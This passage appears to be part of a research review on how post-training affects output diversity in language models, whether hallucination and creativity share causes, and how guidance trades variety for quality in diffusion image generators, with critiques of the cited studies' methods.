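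In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the diversity and quality of outputs from Llama-3-8B and its post-trained version. They sampled ten outputs per prompt from each model, using open-ended requests from real chatbot users. They counted distinct answers with the *NoveltyBench* classifier and scored quality with a reward model.

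| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 8.13 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (post-trained) | 2.58 | 7.62 |

The base model was 3.15 times as diverse, and the post-trained model scored 5.95 times as high on quality. The researchers followed the protocol of *NoveltyBench*, which rates answers from 1 to 10, so the quality ratio shouldn't be taken too literally. The base model's score of 1.28 is barely above the minimum, and many of its eight distinct answers were probably failures.

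Tasks that call for randomness avoid this problem, because an unpredictable answer is the right one. West and Potts compared the Llama-3.1 base models of 8 and 70 billion parameters with four post-trained versions of each. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid replies per model. The post-trained models were at least roughly ten times as far from a uniform distribution as the base models, and Llama-Instruct answered "7" most of the time. The base models also gave 7 more often than any other number, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing bias.

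When asked for ten random numbers at once, every post-trained model most often gave a sequence with no repeats. Only about one in 650 truly random sequences of this kind has no repeats. Three repeats is the most common result in a truly random sequence, and it was also the most common result for the base models.

The researchers also had the models play games against an opponent that could see their move probabilities. In rock paper scissors, the opponent always played the move that beat the model's most likely move. In hide and seek, it searched the model's most likely hiding place. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the larger models.

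| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, full post-training | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

All the models were too predictable, though the base model was the least predictable. Supervised fine-tuning alone increased predictability less than the full recipes, which also include preference tuning.

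In the poetry test, the base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests, but the preferred poem in only one and the most pleasant poem in none. Each contest had only 15 poems, five from each of three models, so this result is much less certain than the results for numbers and games.

### Sameness within and across models

*NoveltyBench* shows how narrow post-trained models can be on everyday requests. Zhang and colleagues drew ten answers per prompt from 20 such models at a temperature of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 distinct answers and GPT-4o 2.88. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota in all five of the answers the paper prints, while eight of the researchers named eight different cars. The eight researchers, who all came from one institution, gave more diverse answers than most of the models did. (For a buyer who wants dependable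 advice, the same Toyota every time may be better.)

Smaller models were usually more diverse. Gemma 2 averaged 5.66 distinct answers with 2 billion parameters and 3.03 with 27 billion. This extra diversity wasn't always useful. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters gave the most distinct answers of any model, 6.74, but it scored 2.81 for diversity and quality combined, while the 405-billion-parameter Llama scored 3.39.

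Jiang and colleagues found that different models also give similar responses. They drew 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from more than 70 models and used embeddings to compare the responses' meanings. In the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between one model's responses to a prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. A user who consults several chatbots may therefore get less variety than expected.

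A similarity of 0.8 between responses is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity of responses to unrelated prompts, which is only 0.1 to 0.2, but they note in a revised version of their paper that this isn't a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a stricter one from pairs of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The responses in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so they were still more alike than the baseline pairs, but by less than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggested.

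When re-examined, the models' metaphors about time showed one dominant idea, the river, and a long tail of rare ones. In this best-known example, the metaphors had earlier appeared to form two groups, rivers and weavers. Of 2,150 responses from 43 of the original models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. Of 750 responses from 15 other models, 80.5% used a river.

Nobody knows how often people would choose the river, one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but they suspected that most of the "human" answers came from language models, so they didn't report them as a baseline.

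Neither *NoveltyBench* nor *Artificial Hivemind* compares models before and after post-training, so neither can show that post-training caused the sameness they found in model outputs. Shared training data or training on other models' outputs may also contribute, and *Artificial Hivemind* leaves the cause open.

### Counting only the good outputs

Shypula and colleagues argue that diversity among bad outputs is worthless, and count only outputs that are both acceptable and different from one another. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that specify the input but not what the program should do with it, and drew 32 programs per task from each model. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test. Two programs counted as the same if they gave the same outputs on all the tests, however different their code looked. In its simplest form, their measure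 is

effective diversity = number of distinct valid outputs / number of outputs

Suppose a base model generates 32 programs, and 8 are valid and all different. Its effective diversity, the share of programs that are both valid and distinct, is 25%. A post-trained model also generates 32 programs, and 24 are valid, but half of those are duplicates. That leaves 12 distinct valid programs, for an effective diversity of 37.5%. The post-trained model gives the user more distinct valid programs to choose from, even though it produces more duplicates.

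The study found this pattern in real models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families. Post-trained models had higher effective diversity than base models, by 1.54 standard deviations for those trained with reinforcement learning, but they were less diverse on a conventional measure based on embeddings. Preference-tuned models produced more duplicates among their valid programs than models with supervised fine-tuning alone. Preference tuning therefore reduced diversity among valid programs, but it produced enough additional valid programs to make up for the loss.

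Post-trained models had a similar advantage on 100 creative-writing prompts, but another language model judged both the quality and the similarity of the stories. The standard for programs was easier to check but very low, since a pointless program could still count as valid.

The same reasoning changes the Llama-3-8B comparison. On the combined score that Zhang and colleagues use, ten distinct answers with a quality of 1.28 each would get only 1.28 out of 10, while a single answer rated 7.62 followed by nine copies of it would get 1.7. Someone who reads the outputs in order is better off with the repetitive model. The base model might be better if a user could draw thousands of outputs and had an easy way to find the good ones, because the post-trained model may run out of new answers sooner.

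Padmakumar and colleagues found that post-training OLMo-7B raised both the novelty and the quality of its output in poetry, stories and tool use. In stories, quality rose from 0.77 to 0.85 and originality from 0.37 to 0.42. They didn't measure diversity, and they tested only one pair of models. They also note that an earlier study found that RLHF reduced originality when measured against a large collection of internet text.

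### Why a higher temperature doesn't restore the range

If post-training sharpens a distribution, raising the temperature might seem to reverse it. The formula for the trained model shows why it doesn't. Applying a temperature T to whole answers gives

π₀(y)^(1/T) × exp(r(y) / (βT))

A higher temperature affects the second factor in the same way as a stronger penalty. With β at 0.1, a temperature of 10 gives the same milder reward factor as the β = 1 row. But the higher temperature also flattens the earlier model's probabilities in the first factor, so gibberish becomes common, as the 1,000 bad tokens did in the first worked example.

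West and Potts report that the bias in random numbers persisted after they used temperature to adjust for entropy. Jiang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 2, with min-p at 0.1 to remove gibberish. The most extreme repetition became less common, but 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) measures the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, and finds that post-training reduces it sharply near the start of the output. If the opening words commit a model to writing about a river, randomness in later words mostly changes how it describes the river. The branching factor also falls in base models as they write. When Yang replaced the model's own opening with random tokens, in both base and post-trained models, the branching factor jumped and then fell again as the model continued.

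Models can often still produce the answers missing from their samples. When Zhang and colleagues kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time, three leading models roughly matched the diversity of the human group. The changed context made other answers highly probable, whereas raising the temperature can only flatten the probabilities for the original prompt.

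### Whether post-training has to reduce diversity

In the direct comparisons of Llama models, quality rose and raw diversity fell under the particular training that developers used. That training scored each answer separately, so it couldn't reward variety. When a model is asked for a random number, "7" is as good an answer as "4", so a model that always answers "7" gets the same average reward as one that picks evenly. Only the penalty for drifting from the earlier model favors the more varied model, and it preserves whatever spread the earlier model had, including its biases.

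Scoring a batch of answers together, rather than one answer at a time, would let the reward depend on how much the answers differ. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports gains in both diversity and quality from this kind of training. West and Potts, whose results show some of the clearest losses after post-training, leave open whether the tradeoff is inherent.

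## Tests of whether hallucination and creativity share causes

The failures counted in the comparisons of base and post-trained models were mostly outputs that fell short of a task's standard. Hallucination is a more specific failure, in which a model presents something false or unsupported as fact. Some researchers claim that models hallucinate for the same reason that they can be creative. If they are right, developers who want a truthful model may have to accept a less creative one. One of the proofs described earlier links new statements to false ones, but it concerns arbitrary facts and counts every new statement as a hallucination, even a true one, so experiments have to settle whether the claim holds more generally.

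### The argument for a common source

Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective*, ask whether hallucinations can contain creativity, which they define as output that is both novel and useful. Their historical examples are Copernicus, whose sun-centred model of the solar system people first dismissed as a factual error, and Fleming, who discovered penicillin by accident. They also cite brain research suggesting that creative thinking recombines memories instead of just retrieving them, and they liken this to hallucination in models. They report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, holds a similar view. They suggest letting a model hallucinate freely and then refining the results into something valuable.

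The historical examples are weak. Copernicus's critics called his model false, but it was closer to the truth than theirs, whereas a birthday that a chatbot invents stays wrong. The examples also leave out the errors that led nowhere. Bown, in *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, objects to Altman's claim because people are quite good at being creative without getting their facts wrong. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) similarly distinguishes hallucination, which violates accuracy, from creativity, which doesn't have to. For example, a poem about a talking river is new, but readers don't take it as fact.

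In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) tested whether hallucinations resemble stories. They borrow the word "confabulation" from psychiatry, where it means producing a false memory with no intention to deceive. They argue that people often use stories to make sense of incomplete information. They used a classifier to score each response in three collections of dialogue, from 0 (not a story) to 1 (clearly a story).

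| Collection | Who wrote the hallucinated responses | Hallucinated | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

Hallucinated responses were more story-like in all three collections. But the gap was largest where people wrote the responses and almost disappeared where ChatGPT did, so we can learn little from this result about how language models work. A response can also resemble a story without being creative, as a dull, made-up account of a trip to the supermarket does. Sui and colleagues report that story-like responses were more coherent, but the link was very weak, with a measure of fit of 0.004 out of a maximum of 1.

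Sui, Duede and colleagues are more cautious in their later paper, *Critical Confabulation* (2026), which argues that controlled hallucination can help fill gaps in historical knowledge without giving up accuracy. But if a historian asks for speculation and the model labels it as such, the output isn't a hallucination in the sense used here, because nobody has presented it as fact.

Fingscheidt, Blumenberg and Möller (2026) give the broadest version of the argument for a shared cause in *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI*. They point out that always taking the most probable token would minimise the chance of error at each step if the model's probabilities were accurate. Real systems sample instead because the results are more useful, and they describe the sampling settings as controls for the degree of hallucination.

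A driving-video generator that predicts image patches much as a language model predicts tokens illustrates this. With top-k set to 1, the video froze after four frames because each patch's most likely next value was its current one. With top-k at 50, a car turned left at the crossing. At 200, a pedestrian walked across, and at 500, a pedestrian got on a horse in the middle of the road. In another video made at 200, a thin skyscraper drifted into view and turned into a pole.

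These videos show that a generator needs some randomness for anything to happen, but not that it needs errors. A pedestrian crossing the road is new but possible, while a skyscraper that turns into a pole is an error. Fingscheidt and colleagues call both hallucination, and once the word covers every departure from the most probable output, creativity and hallucination share a cause by definition.

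Their text example suggests the opposite. They asked a small Llama 3 model which river flows through the German city of Braunschweig (the Oker). With no min-p cutoff, the model wrote "Ocker", which isn't a river. At a min-p of 0.06 it named the Oste, and at 0.15 it named the Oder and then, in the same sentence, denied that the Oder flows through Braunschweig. They interpret that denial as a trend towards truthfulness, but one answer per setting can't establish a trend, and even the strictest setting didn't produce the right river. As in the temperature experiments, stricter sampling couldn't supply a fact that the model apparently didn't have.

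### Three claims that need different evidence

The idea of a shared cause combines three claims:

- The same sampling process produces both creative and false outputs, so changing it within one model changes both.
- Reducing hallucination reduces creativity, and the other way round.
- More creative models hallucinate more than less creative ones.

Three claims about hallucination and creativity need separate tests, because any of them can be true without the others. To test whether the same sampling process produces both, researchers have to vary the sampling of a single model. To test whether reducing hallucination also reduces creativity, they need to apply a method known to reduce hallucination and measure creativity before and after. To test whether more creative models hallucinate more, they have to compare many models.

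### Reading answers from different layers

*Shakespearean Sparks* (He, Zhang and Cheng, 2025) provides the most direct test of the first claim. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which revises the output of the one before. Normally the software turns only the last layer's output into token probabilities. He, Zhang and Cheng also read out answers from earlier layers, using a technique that makes them reasonably meaningful. Earlier layers tend to be less certain, so their answers should vary more.

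The study tested four Llama models with 1 to 13 billion parameters on trivia questions and real search queries, keeping only questions with at least three accepted answers. For each question, it sampled 50 answers from every layer, at temperatures of 0.6 and 1. The hallucination score was the share of answers that were wrong, and the creativity score was the number of different meanings among the correct answers.

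Hallucination and creativity scores both rose when the temperature increased from 0.6 to 1. The researchers conclude that creativity always comes with hallucination, and report that the tradeoff held across layers and model sizes.

He and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of creativity is narrow and leaves out originality in open-ended tasks. Their score measures what this report calls diversity among valid answers, not novelty. In one of their examples, the question is what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. "Nothing happens" and "The seeds pass through you" count as two kinds of creativity, though neither answer is surprising.

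The count may not measure diversity of ideas. An answer is correct if it contains an accepted answer, and it starts a new group if its embedding has a similarity below 0.8 to every existing group. Suppose one answer is "Paris" and another is "Paris, where my aunt worked as a nurse". Both contain the right city, but the second might differ enough in meaning to start a new group. Higher temperatures produce more such digressions, which could raise the creativity score even if the model gives no new answers.

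The definition does make one part of the result more convincing. Because only correct answers count, extra errors leave fewer answers to sort into groups, which should lower the creativity score. An invented example with 50 answers per setting shows what has to happen for both scores to rise:

| Setting | Correct answers | Groups of correct answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 40 | 2 | 20% |
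| Medium temperature | 30 | 5 | 40% |
| Very high temperature | 3 | 3 | 94% |

As the temperature rises from low to medium, the model gives fewer correct answers, but those answers are more varied, so the hallucination and creativity scores both rise. At very high temperatures, too few answers are correct, so the creativity score falls while the hallucination score keeps rising. The two scores can therefore rise together only over part of the temperature range, and both temperatures in the experiment happened to lie within that part.

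The researchers also combined the two scores to find the best layer in each model. They rescaled creativity so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest 1, then gave it the same weight as the share of right answers. The best layer was the 8th of 32 in Llama 2-7B and the 4th of 40 in Llama 2-13B, but the 30th of 32 in Llama 3-8B. The rescaling makes these results hard to interpret, because if a model's layers ranged from two to three groups of correct answers, the one additional group would count as much as going from all wrong answers to all right ones.

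The experiment supports the claim that one setting affects both diversity and error, but it isn't evidence that diversity depends on error. In the worked example at the start, the same high temperature made the good tokens more varied and the bad ones more common, yet a cutoff removed the bad ones without reducing diversity. Real models mix good and bad tokens in their rankings, which makes them hard to tell apart, but better information could make this easier.

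### Methods that are meant to reduce hallucination

Lowering the temperature is a poor test of the second claim, because it reduces diversity but often leaves the hallucination rate about the same. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya et al., 2025) instead tests three methods that other researchers designed to make models more factual. Banerjee and colleagues expected all three to make models less creative.

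In Chain of Verification, a model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the draft, answers them, and then uses those answers to write a final version. For example, after drafting a list of politicians born in New York, the model might write and answer a question about where each one was born, then remove those born elsewhere.

Decoding by contrasting layers, or DoLa, changes the token probabilities. At each step it finds the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the last layer's, and subtracts that layer's log probabilities from the last layer's. This favors tokens that gained probability between the two layers. Suppose a model is about to name the capital of Australia. An early layer gives Sydney 60% and Canberra 10%, while the last layer gives Sydney 50% and Canberra 40%. Ordinary sampling would pick Sydney more often. Subtracting log probabilities is equivalent to dividing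 the probabilities, which gives 0.83 for Sydney and 4 for Canberra. Rescaling these two values to sum to 100% gives Canberra 83%.

Retrieval-augmented generation looks up documents related to the prompt and adds them to the prompt, so the model can use them as well as its training. Here, the software added the three best-matching passages from a collection of programming tutorials, documentation and code.

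The first of the two benchmarks, NeoCoder, has 199 programming problems and gradually forbids more of the usual techniques for solving them. The researchers scored "convergent creativity" as the share of programs that worked and obeyed the restrictions, and "divergent creativity" as the share of a program's techniques that didn't appear in about 30 human solutions to the same problem. If a program uses five techniques and one is missing from the human solutions, it scores 20%. In the other benchmark, CS4, a model revises a story to meet between 7 and 39 requirements. There, divergent creativity measures how rarely the story repeats sequences of two to four words.

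The table shows approximate changes in divergent creativity relative to the same model without the method. The researchers ran five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on the programs and three of them on the stories.

| Method | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Up to +12.5% for Llama 1B; +2% to +4% for Llama 8B and Qwen-coder 7B; −3% to +2% for Mistral 7B | +5% to +8% for Llama 1B and 8B; about +2% for Mistral 7B |
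| DoLa | Mostly −0.5% to −2.5% | About −8% for Llama 1B; −2% to −3% for the others |
| Retrieval | Between −5% and +3% | Not tested |

These are relative changes, so the largest is smaller than it looks. If 10% of a model's techniques were new initially, a 12.5% gain would raise that share to 11.25%. None of the methods changed convergent creativity much.

The results don't fit the claim that making a model more factual always makes it less creative. But Banerjee and colleagues measured only creativity on these tasks. They assumed that the methods reduce hallucination based on earlier research, which concerned factual questions rather than programs and stories. The flat convergent scores suggest that the methods may have prevented few errors here, because removing mistakes from programs should have made more of them work. If the error rate didn't fall, the experiment can't show how reducing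 errors affects creativity.

The creativity scores have problems too. The divergent score for programs counts an odd technique even if it breaks the program. The score for stories, like other measures of word overlap, is high for gibberish. A small drop in these scores with DoLa could therefore mean less invention or just less nonsense.

DoLa's min-p cutoff might have reduced its scores just as much without the contrast between layers. DoLa applies min-p at 0.1 to the last layer's probabilities, while the comparison runs sampled from the full distribution at a temperature of 1.

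Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the questions in Chain of Verification make a model explore more solutions instead of committing to its first idea. They didn't test which step causes the improvement. A second draft might help even without the questions, and an easy test would be to have the model revise its answer once without verification. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the small effect of retrieval to poor matches between the programming problems, which read like little stories, and the retrieved passages, which were technical.

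They also trained simple classifiers to predict from each layer's activity whether a program would score as divergently creative. Early layers predicted this best. Boosting the five most predictive layers and suppressing the five least predictive ones raised divergent creativity in the Llama and Qwen models without lowering convergent creativity. This is closer to a test of causes because the researchers changed the layers' activity instead of only observing it. But they again didn't measure hallucination, and classifiers trained on Llama's outputs failed when applied to Qwen.

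Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured both hallucination and creativity in *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*. They gave six models 100 open-ended tasks from ten scientific fields, such as designing a quantum communication protocol, and collected ten responses to each. The prompts ranged from strict to relaxed, and some added retrieved documents. Several language models scored the responses from 1 to 5, and people checked the classifications. A response that scored at least 4 for originality, 4 for value and 3 for feasibility was an "intelligent hallucination". A response with factual errors, contradictions or violations of scientific principles was a "defective hallucination", and the rest were neutral.

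Yang and colleagues report that reducing defective responses didn't necessarily make a model less innovative, and that the relationship between the two kinds of response was nonlinear. That is evidence against the second claim. The label "intelligent hallucination" is misleading, though, because a response can meet all three thresholds without being false. An accurate, original and workable proposal would qualify, and most people would call that a good idea. The study therefore suggests that a model can make fewer errors while keeping its good ideas, but it doesn't show that falsehoods are useful.

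Their combined score also works differently from how they describe it. With I for the share of intelligent responses and D for the share of defective ones, it is

score = 0.6 × I + 0.4 × (1 − D − I) = 0.4 + 0.2 × I − 0.4 × D

The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are meant to favour intelligent responses. But neutral responses also earn 0.4, so the score rewards avoiding errors twice as much as having better ideas. Turning a defective response into a neutral one adds 0.4, while turning a neutral response into an intelligent one adds only 0.2.

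### Comparing 79 models

*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of the third claim. It introduces a benchmark called Whiteboard that scores imagination and hallucination on the same output. Earlier benchmarks usually measured them on different outputs, so researchers couldn't tell whether the imaginative answers were also the false ones.

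Each prompt states what the model may and may not invent. In one story task, Priya has to lead visitors out of a building with flickering lights. The prompt supplies a sheet of facts, including that the marble floor has raised cracks and that Priya remembers left and right by touch. One model had her follow the cracks with her hands as a map to the exit. This counts as imagination because the idea is new but uses only facts from the sheet. In another task, Otto can identify coins by their weight and must return a lost pouch. A model wrote that he recognised the coins as those used at a particular spice stall, whose owner knew the customer. The sheet supports neither claim, so both count as hallucination.

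The researchers gave 79 models from 18 providers the same 80 prompts, collected one response to each, and obtained 6,229 usable outputs. A fixed program, rather than a language model, scored the outputs for seven kinds of imagination, such as analogy and storytelling, and nine kinds of hallucination, such as invented details and wrong citations. The researchers then ranked the models on each score and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the most imaginative models hallucinate the most, and −1 that they hallucinate the least.

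The researchers calculated 189 correlations, one for each combination of seven kinds of imagination, nine kinds of hallucination and three ways of scoring. After corrections for chance and for two possible distortions, 23 remained significant, and all but one of those were negative. For example, models that told better stories within the given facts tended to invent fewer unsupported details, with correlations of −0.56 to −0.66. The researchers also compared all the models' responses to each prompt. The correlation was negative for all 55 prompts with enough variation in the scores, with a median of −0.63. They conclude that imagination is an antidote to hallucination.

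The results are strong evidence against the claim that more imaginative models hallucinate more, if imagination means what the benchmark measures. They are weaker evidence for the antidote, because the 22 negative correlations come from only nine different pairs of traits, most of which appear under more than one scoring method. The scoring also favours negative correlations.

One of the three methods multiplies a novelty score by a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the output follows the prompt. Suppose two stories each have a novelty score of 0.8. The first fully matches the fact sheet, so its score stays at 0.8. The second departs from the fact sheet, so its score is multiplied by 0.5 and falls to 0.4. This departure also raises the second story's hallucination score, which makes the two scores negatively related although the stories are equally novel. Tang and colleagues reduced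 this risk by using separate signals for the two scores, but separate signals can still detect the same mistake. They themselves describe the strongest pairs as one operation seen from two sides.

Another scoring method subtracts part of the hallucination score from the imagination score, and part of the imagination score from the hallucination score. The aim was to remove any link that the formulas create, but subtraction can also create one. If two models both score 0.6 for imagination and their hallucination scores are 0.1 and 0.5, subtracting half the hallucination score leaves imagination scores of 0.55 and 0.35. The model that hallucinates more now appears less imaginative. The strongest correlation in the study, −0.81 between good analogies and false ones, comes from this method.

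The remaining method does neither, and it produced six significant correlations, all negative, between −0.51 and −0.60. These are the best evidence in the study but also the most fragile, because leaving out all the models from a single provider could remove most of them.

General ability explains much of the overall pattern. Across all scores, the correlation between imagination and hallucination was −0.41, but it shrank to −0.09 when the researchers compared models of similar ability. This adjustment may be too strong. For models without a public ranking, the researchers used the models' other imagination scores to measure ability, which removed some of the trait under study. The 22 negative correlations for particular pairs also remained after the same adjustment. Still, the simplest explanation for the overall correlation is that capable models follow instructions better, which improves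 both scores.

The pattern was weaker in human ratings. Two annotators rated 6,640 outputs for imagination and unsupported content, and their ratings agreed fairly well with the program's scores on each. This agreement confirmed that the program measures something like imagination and something like hallucination. But the correlation between the annotators' two ratings across models was only −0.14, with a 95% interval from −0.37 to 0.11, so the ratings did not confirm that the two are opposed. They also did not support the idea of useful hallucination, because the annotators judged that the task permitted only about a fifth of the unsupported content, and this share was nearly the same for every kind.

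The benchmark is also too coarse to rank individual models. Among the 58 models with complete results, differences between models accounted for only 0.41% of the variation in imagination scores, while differences between prompts accounted for 74.5%. Only 54 of 1,653 pairs of models differed significantly in imagination. As a group, the newest flagship models didn't stand out on either trait, though the grouping was crude. It included GPT-4.1-nano, a very small model, and left out o3.

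He and colleagues also compared models and found the opposite, with larger Llama models scoring higher on both creativity and hallucination. They tested only four models, from different generations of the Llama series, so the models differed in more than size. Whiteboard's comparison of 79 models deserves more weight, despite the problems with its scoring.

### Differences between models and changes within a model

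A negative correlation between models can coexist with a tradeoff inside every one of them. Skilled typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners, yet any typist who speeds up makes more mistakes. The same can happen with language models, as in this invented example of three models that each write ten proposals at two temperatures:

| Model | Original ideas, low temperature | False claims, low temperature | Original ideas, high temperature | False claims, high temperature |
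|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2 | 20% | 4 | 40% |
| Average | 4 | 12% | 6 | 30% |
| Strong | 6 | 5% | 8 | 25% |

At either temperature, the models with more original ideas make fewer false claims, so a study like Whiteboard would report a negative correlation. But raising the temperature gives every model two more original ideas and a much higher rate of false claims, so a study like He and colleagues' would report a tradeoff. Both findings would be correct, because a stronger model has a better frontier and changing the temperature moves each model along its own frontier.

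Models also need to be compared at the same settings. If a researcher ran the weak model at the low temperature and the strong one at the high temperature, the strong model would have more original ideas (8 against 2) and more false claims (25% against 20%), making it look as if creative models hallucinate more. Whiteboard avoids this by using the same temperature for all models on each type of task, but a comparison of chatbots at their default settings might not.

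Users who switch to a better model may get both more good ideas and fewer errors, but they shouldn't expect both from changing the temperature of a single model, at least once it is already in a sensible range.

Tang and colleagues' figures don't support their description of the negative correlation as a regularity within models. Even the correlations for single prompts compare different models' responses, because each model answered each prompt only once in the main experiment. To find out what happens within a model, researchers would have to run each model at several temperatures and check whether its two scores rise together.

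One study came close to measuring how each model's imagination and hallucination change with temperature. It reran 43 of its models at a temperature of 0 as well as at 0.85, and the correlation across models became more negative, going from −0.33 to −0.72. Random sampling therefore isn't the source of the negative correlation. But the study compared the models with one another at each temperature and checked how far the rankings agreed, and didn't report the changes within each model.

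## Evidence from image generators and other diffusion models

The tests on language models couldn't settle whether new and false outputs share a source, partly because nobody can trace a sentence back to the exact process that produced it. Researchers can now come close to tracing images this way for small image generators. Many image generators are diffusion models, which work very differently from models that write one token at a time but also have a tradeoff between variety and quality.

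### How noise becomes an image

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to training images and have a neural network estimate the noise. They do this at every noise level, from faint grain to pure static. The trained model then generates an image in four steps:

1. The software fills the frame with random noise.
2. The network estimates how much of each pixel is noise.
3. The software removes a little of the estimated noise.
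4. It repeats the previous two steps, sometimes a thousand times, until the image is clean.

The network's estimate is equivalent to the score function, which gives the direction to change the pixels to make the noisy image more probable. Different starting noise leads to a different image. The network also takes the user's prompt as input at every step.

### Precision and recall

*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) splits a generator's performance into two numbers. Precision is the share of its outputs that look real, and recall is the share of the real variety it covers. Suppose the real photos show ten breeds of dog equally often. A generator that draws one breed perfectly has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. One that draws all ten breeds but deforms four dogs in ten has a precision of 60% and a recall of 100%.

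Precision is much like validity, and recall is a kind of diversity measured against real examples. Neither measures novelty, so a generator that only reproduced its training photos would score very well on both.

### Exchanging variety for quality

BigGAN, an image generator that Brock, Donahue and Simonyan introduced in 2018, turns a list of random numbers into an image in a single pass. Its "truncation trick" redraws any number that falls too far from zero. Numbers near zero were common during training, so the network makes better images from them. A stricter limit makes the images look better but more alike.

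Ho and Salimans gave diffusion models a similar control in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). At each step, the network estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without it. The software then exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = e(x) + g × (e(x, prompt) − e(x))

Here x is the noisy image, e is the network's estimate and g is the strength of the guidance. At g = 1 the model simply follows the prompt. Higher values push the image further towards the features that distinguish images generated with the prompt from those generated without it.

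For finished images, this roughly multiplies each image's probability by p(prompt | image) to the power g − 1, where p(prompt | image) is the chance that the image belongs to that prompt. For the prompt "a dog", suppose this chance is 95% for a clear picture of a dog, 60% for a dog half hidden behind a sofa and 5% for a picture with no dog.

| Guidance | Clear dogs | Half-hidden dogs | No dog |
|---|---|---|---|
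| 1 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 66% | 33% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 89% | 11% | almost 0% |

Raising g from 1 to 2 removes nearly all the failures and keeps most of the half-hidden dogs. Raising it to 5 removes the last 0.7% of failures along with two thirds of the remaining half-hidden dogs, which were perfectly good images. The formula has the same form as the one for post-training with a reward, and it reduces variety for the same reason. (Real samplers apply guidance at every noise level, so the numbers are only illustrative, and very strong guidance also distorts colours.)

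### Guidance that costs less variety

*Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) describes autoguidance, which replaces the estimate made without a prompt with one from a smaller, less trained version of the same model. Because both versions receive the prompt, their estimates differ mainly where the weaker one makes more mistakes. Exaggerating this difference moves the image away from those mistakes.

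In the dog example, suppose the weak model produces 40% clear dogs, 32% half-hidden dogs and 28% pictures with no dog. Autoguidance at g = 5 would give about 55.5%, 44.4% and 0.1%. The failures almost disappear, but clear and half-hidden dogs stay in their original ratio of 5 to 4 because the weak model has the same ratio as the strong one. If the weak model rarely produced half-hidden dogs, autoguidance would produce too many of them.

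In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality in Diffusion Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) kept the ordinary form of guidance but applied it only at middle noise levels. They skipped the other levels because they found that guidance was harmful at high noise levels, where the image's overall layout takes shape, and largely unnecessary at low ones.

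Both methods seem to improve the tradeoff itself. On ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels, limiting the interval improved the record Fréchet inception distance from 1.81 to 1.40, and autoguidance reached 1.25. This measure compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. It gets worse if images look wrong or lack variety, so merely exchanging quality for variety, or the reverse, shouldn't produce a record. But because it combines the two, it can't show how much each improved.

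### Why a perfect fit produces nothing new

Guidance changes how a trained network is used, but it doesn't explain where new images come from. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from a puzzle. If a network learned the ideal score function for its training images exactly, it could only reproduce those images. The ideal score is

s(x) = Σᵢ Wᵢ × (a yᵢ − x) / (1 − a²)

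where yᵢ is training image i, a is the share of the original signal that remains, and Wᵢ is the probability that the noisy image x began as yᵢ. Each training image pulls on x in proportion to that probability.

As noise is removed, an image drifts towards the training image it most likely came from, which makes that origin more likely still. Take a training set with two one-pixel images, black at −1 and white at +1. When half of the variance is noise (a² = 0.5), a pixel at 0.2 has a 64% probability of having started as white, so it drifts towards white. By the time the noise has fallen to a tenth of the variance, the pixel has reached about 0.6 and the probability is over 99.99%. The pixel ends at exactly +1. Full-sized images behave in the same way, so a perfectly fitted model would make no errors because it would only reproduce its training images. In the proofs about hallucination, a model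 that only repeats known facts avoids errors in the same way.

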